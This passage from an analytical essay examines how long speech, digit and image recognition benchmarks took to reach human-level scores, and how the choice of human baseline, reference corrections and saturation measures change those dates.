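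Microsoft replied with a stronger result in August 2017. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues reported 5.1% on Switchboard, level with IBM's best transcriber, and 9.8% on CallHome. They had added more models, enlarged the vocabulary, and included 25 more hours of CallHome recordings in the training data. Some of the new language models predicted the next word using everything both speakers had said earlier in the conversation.

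The new system therefore had context that Microsoft's own transcribers had lacked. Appen's transcribers are the fairer comparison. The system matched the best of them on Switchboard, but its error rate on CallHome was still 3 points higher. The Microsoft report claims only that the new system's error rates are lower than those Microsoft had measured for people.

### Could people tell the transcripts apart?

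Word error rate counts a missing "I" the same as a wrong word in the middle of a sentence, so two transcripts with equal rates can contain different kinds of error. On Switchboard, Microsoft's 2016 system substituted a wrong word more often than the transcribers did (3.3 times per 100 words against 2.6) and left words out less often (1.8 against 2.7). Both differences were larger on CallHome.

Stolcke and Droppo found that speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe also tended to be hard for people, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. The most common errors by both the machine and people mostly involved short words like "a", "the" and "it".

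The machine made one kind of error far more often than the transcribers did. It wrote an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh" or "um" 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, compared with four and five times for the transcribers. Speakers say "uh" when they want to go on and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to go on, so the mistake reverses the meaning, but it adds only about 0.2 points to the word error rate.

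The machine also treated each side of a conversation as a single speaker. In two CallHome recordings, a second person shared the line, and the machine's error rates for those two people were 37.5% and 64.7%.

To find out whether people would notice such differences, Stolcke and Droppo set up a guessing game at a speech-processing conference in New Orleans in 2017. Over four days, visitors to their stand saw randomly chosen utterances on which the human and machine transcripts disagreed. The screen showed both transcripts alongside the reference, with the errors highlighted, and visitors had to pick which of the two was human. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

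Most of the visitors knew something about speech processing, and the researchers had told them about the "uh-huh" mistake, so this is decent evidence that the errors look alike in writing. But technical problems kept the visitors from hearing the recordings, and a listener might have found some errors much less excusable than others. The sample is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 58%.

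### New records and a corrected reference

*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports that an IBM system combining four neural networks reached error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's best transcriber had scored 5.1% and 6.8%, so the system had reached parity on both parts by the stricter baseline.

They acknowledged three reasons the Switchboard comparison might favor the machine. Most of the test speakers were in the training data, the team had tuned some settings on the test set itself, and the measured human error rate might be too high. Their results on three other tests, where people still made fewer errors, support the concern about tuning. On tests from 2002 and 2004, the system had error rates of 6.3% and 5.2%, against 6.0% and 4.7% for people. On the two parts of a 2003 test, it had error rates of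 7.2% and 5.9%, while the human rate for the whole test was 4.5%.

For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to check the Switchboard reference transcripts against the audio. Most of the corrections reversed changes made by a script that had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. Using the corrected transcripts alone lowered the measured error rates of six machine systems by 1.7 to 2.4 points, two to three times the gap between Microsoft's 5.9% and IBM's 5.1%. With further changes to the scoring, such as ignoring missed "uh-huhs", the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from the published 4.3% to 2.3%.

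Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from human transcription services and scored them the same way. The best two had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. Two cheaper ones had error rates of 11.7% and 13.0%, mainly because they left out more words. Some of these errors may come from the scoring, since the cheaper transcripts did not separate the speakers. One company supplied both the best transcript, at $2.75 a minute, and the worst, a "first draft" at $0.79 a minute.

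IBM's system clearly beat all four services, even though the linguist who corrected the reference could consult the services' transcripts but not the machines'. The system did have the advantage of receiving speech already cut into utterances. None of the services worked as carefully as Appen had in 2017, and Faria and colleagues did not rescore Appen's transcripts. If the corrected references lowered Appen's best score by as much as they lowered the machines' scores, it would fall from 5.1% to between 2.7% and 3.4%. IBM's 2021 system scored 2.7% at the same stage of the rescoring.

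## Counting the years from release to human level

The time to human level runs from a benchmark's starting date to the date a machine first matched the human baseline. A benchmark can have more than one starting date, because its recordings or photographs may be older than the test set and the organizers may have changed the test. The end date depends on the choice of human baseline. The table uses baselines from the preceding sections. Where a test has several starting dates, the table lists the year counts in the same order.

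| Test | Starting dates | Human baseline | Crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1995 | about 0.75% | 1995 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1995 | 0.2%, within sampling error | 2012 | 17 |
| MNIST | 1995 | 0.2%, strictly | by 2021 | up to 26 |
| Switchboard | 1991, 2000 | 5.9% | 2016 | 25, 16 |
| Switchboard | 1991, 2000 | 5.1% | 2017 | 26, 17 |
| Switchboard | 1991, 2000 | 4% | not by 2021 | over 30, over 21 |
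| ImageNet | 2009, 2010, 2012 | 12% | 2013 | 4, 3, 1 |
| ImageNet | 2009, 2010, 2012 | 5.1% | 2015 | 6, 5, 3 |
| ImageNet | 2009, 2010, 2012 | 3% | 2016 | 7, 6, 4 |
| ImageNet | 2009, 2010, 2012 | 2.4% | 2017 | 8, 7, 5 |

MNIST took 17 years, counting from the AT&T paper to the Swiss committee's 23 errors, or 18 years counting to DropConnect's 21 errors. Neither result is strictly as low as 0.2%, but the 2021 result of 13 errors is. The 0.75% baseline is a rough figure based on the 1.5% human error rate for the students' digits.

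### Twenty-five years of Switchboard, or sixteen

Texas Instruments recorded the Switchboard conversations in 1990 and 1991. In the abstract of a talk about Microsoft's parity result, Geoff Zweig and colleagues called this the beginning of "over 25 years of intensive effort". That fairly measures how long researchers worked on the problem, but the parity claims are about the NIST 2000 test set, on which machines took 16 or 17 years to reach human level.

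Progress over those years was very uneven. Xiong and colleagues describe a plateau in the mid-2000s at an error rate of around 15%. IBM's 2015 system had an error rate of 8.0%, 23% lower than the company's previous best, and IBM reached 6.6% in 2016. Microsoft reported 5.8% that autumn and 5.1% in August 2017. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a survey of published results in vision and language, calls this pattern "stagnation followed by burst". Anyone extrapolating from the plateau would have expected parity much later, if at all.

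On the CallHome part of the same test, systems reached human level in 2016 measured against Microsoft's transcribers, but not until 2021 measured against IBM's best transcriber.

### ImageNet's winners, year by year

ImageNet's dates are the easiest to check because its organizers ran a contest every year and scored the entries themselves. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning top-5 error for each year: 28% in 2010, 26% in 2011, 16% in 2012, 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015, 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017. The 2017 contest was the last, according to ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017).

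Russakovsky and colleagues report that Clarifai, the 2013 winner, had an error rate of 11.74% using only the contest's training data. That was slightly lower than annotator A2's 12.0%. In February 2015, a paper by He and colleagues reported 4.94%, beating Karpathy's 5.1%. A Microsoft team then won that year's contest with 3.57%, according to ImageNet's website.

Karpathy had guessed that a group of dedicated experts might get down to 3% error. In September 2016, ImageNet listed the winner, a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, at 2.991%. The difference is nine images in 100,000, well within the standard error of about 54 images, and the 3% was a guess rather than a measured score. The 2017 winner's 2.25% is below the 2.4% that Karpathy and A2 achieved when an image counted as correct if either of them got it right, though they had labeled only 204 of the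 same images. No contest winner reached 2%, Karpathy's optimistic lower bound.

Disagreement over the human baseline changes the date of human parity most when machine error is falling slowly. Error fell quickly on ImageNet, where contest winners passed baselines ranging from 12% to 2.4% between 2013 and 2017, so the choice among them moves the date by only four years. On MNIST, where progress was slow, lowering the baseline from 0.75% to 0.2% moves the date by 17 years.

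A different scoring rule can also lengthen the count. Under the one-guess rule of Shankar and colleagues, models reached human level in 2020, eight years rather than three after the 2012 version of ImageNet.

### From untrained to trained people

The baselines above mostly come from people who had practised. AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, also wanted to know when machines had passed beginners. For its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the test on Karpathy's web page. They got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%. They were staff and friends, not a random sample, and each spent as long as they were willing to.

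A median of 81% correct means an error rate of 19%. The 2012 winner, a convolutional network now usually called AlexNet, was the first contest entry with a lower error rate, at 15.3%. AI Impacts concludes that machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one.

The figure of three years from untrained to trained human level is sound, given the 5.1% baseline. The figure of 14 years to the untrained level depends on a starting date of 1998, which AI Impacts gives for LeNet. But the 1995 AT&T paper had already tested several versions of LeNet, and ImageNet was not released until 2009. Machines reached the untrained level three years after that release, and the trained level about three years later. The 14-year figure describes the history of image recognition and should not be compared with the durations in the table.

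### A normalized progress score

To compare tests with very different error rates, one can rescale each so that the starting error counts as 0 and the human baseline as 1:

progress = (starting error − current error) / (starting error − human error)

If the starting error on ImageNet is the 28.2% of 2010 and the human error is 5.1%, the gap is 23.1 points. AlexNet's 15.3% in 2012 had closed 12.9 of those points, for a score of 0.56. GoogLeNet's 6.66% in 2014 scores 0.93, and the 4.94% of February 2015 scores 1.01, just past the human mark. If the human error is 3% instead, the gap is 25.2 points and the three results score 0.51, 0.85 and 0.92.

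The early part of this curve is less precise than it looks because the test changed. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organizers replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and changed the list again in 2012. Only 639 classes appeared in all of the first five contests. They consider the yearly results comparable because the number of classes and the amount of training data stayed about the same, which is reasonable for a rough trend. AlexNet's 15.3% error rate also relied on outside training data. Without it, the rate was 16.4%.

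If the starting error is that 16.4%, measured on the test that stayed fixed from then on, GoogLeNet's score is 0.86 instead of 0.93, and the score for February 2015 is still 1.01. A different starting error changes the shape of the curve, but the score is always 1 when the machine's error equals the human error.

The score also makes late progress look small. Cutting the error rate from 6.66% to 4.94% removed a quarter of the errors but added only 0.07 to the score.

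### The Dynabench chart

The best-known chart of benchmarks reaching human level is in *Dynabench*, by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021). They wrote that machines used to take "decades" to surpass estimates of human performance but now did so "within just a few years" on newer datasets. Their chart puts each test's initial performance at −1 and human performance at 0, so a test's height on the chart is its progress score minus one.

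Kiela and three co-authors explained the calculation in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023). Each test's starting point is the best result in the paper that introduced it. They took most later results from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes the updated data, which run from 1998 to 2023 and include MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard.

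Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2023 explanation lists the human error rates used to set the zero line. Readers can't tell whether Switchboard's line is measured against 5.9%, 5.1% or the old 4%, although using 4% would keep the line below zero even in 2021.

The rule for choosing the starting point also changes the shape of the line. The best classifier in the 1995 MNIST paper had an error rate of 0.7%. If MNIST's line starts there and human error is 0.2%, the Swiss committee's 0.23% scores 0.94, and the line climbs slowly for 17 years. If it starts from the 8.4% of the simplest classifier in the same paper, the 0.7% classifier already scores 0.94, and the line is nearly flat from then on.

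### Saturation without a human baseline

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are too close in score to distinguish and near the highest score that seems attainable. They don't use human performance in this definition, noting that human baselines are often missing or inconsistent and that a test can still separate good models after they pass the human level.

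Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best model divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. A value near 1 means that the leading models have similar scores. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items.

The study covered only text benchmarks, but the index is easy to work out for ImageNet from the best entries of each year's top five teams. In 2014, those teams' errors ranged from 6.66% to 9.51%, which gives an index of 0.18, or "low". In 2015 the index is 0.44. In 2016 the errors ranged only from 2.99% to 3.26%, and the index is 0.96, or "very high". ImageNet therefore saturated in 2016 by this measure, a year after machines beat Karpathy's error rate.

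This date also depends on the square-root rule, which treats ImageNet's 100,000 test images as about 316. If all 100,000 are counted, the 2016 gap is more than three times its uncertainty and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test sizes for their own benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for dating when any one of them became saturated.

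A study of 60 benchmarks found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Larger tests were less saturated.

We would not expect so many tests under two years old to be saturated if saturation still took decades. But the index can also be high when the leading models are all stuck at the same poor score, so 42.9% is not the share of young benchmarks on which machines have reached human level.

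### Do benchmarks now saturate faster?

At first sight, the record supports Kiela and colleagues. MNIST and the NIST 2000 test set took 16 to 18 years to reach human level, and ImageNet took three to six. Kiela and colleagues report that GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, saturated within a year. "Decades" somewhat overstates the time for the older tests unless one counts from the Switchboard recordings, but the times clearly got shorter.

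These durations don't show that systems reach human level faster on each new test. Systems reached human level on all three older tests in one burst of progress between 2012 and 2017, as deep neural networks took over digit, image and speech recognition. When systems match humans on several tests at about the same time, the oldest test has automatically lasted longest. MNIST lasted 17 years and ImageNet six, and this 11-year difference comes mostly from MNIST's release 14 years earlier.

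A list of saturated benchmarks is also biased towards short durations for recent tests. If a test was released in 2021 and models reached human level on it by 2026, they took at most five years. A 2021 test on which they will take 15 years is not on the list yet.

Effort differs as well. Park and colleagues count 35 entries in the ImageNet contest of 2010, 123 in 2014 and 172 in 2016. Methods should reach human level sooner on a test that attracts more attempts, even if the problem is no easier and the methods are no better.

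Models can take longer to reach human level on harder tests. After models reached that level on GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, researchers built much harder tests and began to give models few or no worked examples. Contextual AI reports that scores then rose slightly more slowly.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, is a current example. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). If we use a perfect score as the human baseline, the progress score after 22 months is (74.2 − 8)/(100 − 8), or 0.72.

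The error rate on ImageNet once fell almost as fast. Between the 2013 and 2015 contests, the winning error fell from 11.74% to 3.57%, a 70% drop in two years. The comparison is crude because Claude could use tools, and because the last errors on a test are often the hardest to remove or come from faulty labels that no system should match. Still, it gives little reason to think that errors on the newer test are falling much faster than they did on ImageNet at its quickest.

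The record supports the more modest claim that a new benchmark now stays useful for fewer years than MNIST or Switchboard did. To find out whether machines also make the same amount of progress in less time, researchers would need to compare tests of similar difficulty that started with similar scores and received similar effort.
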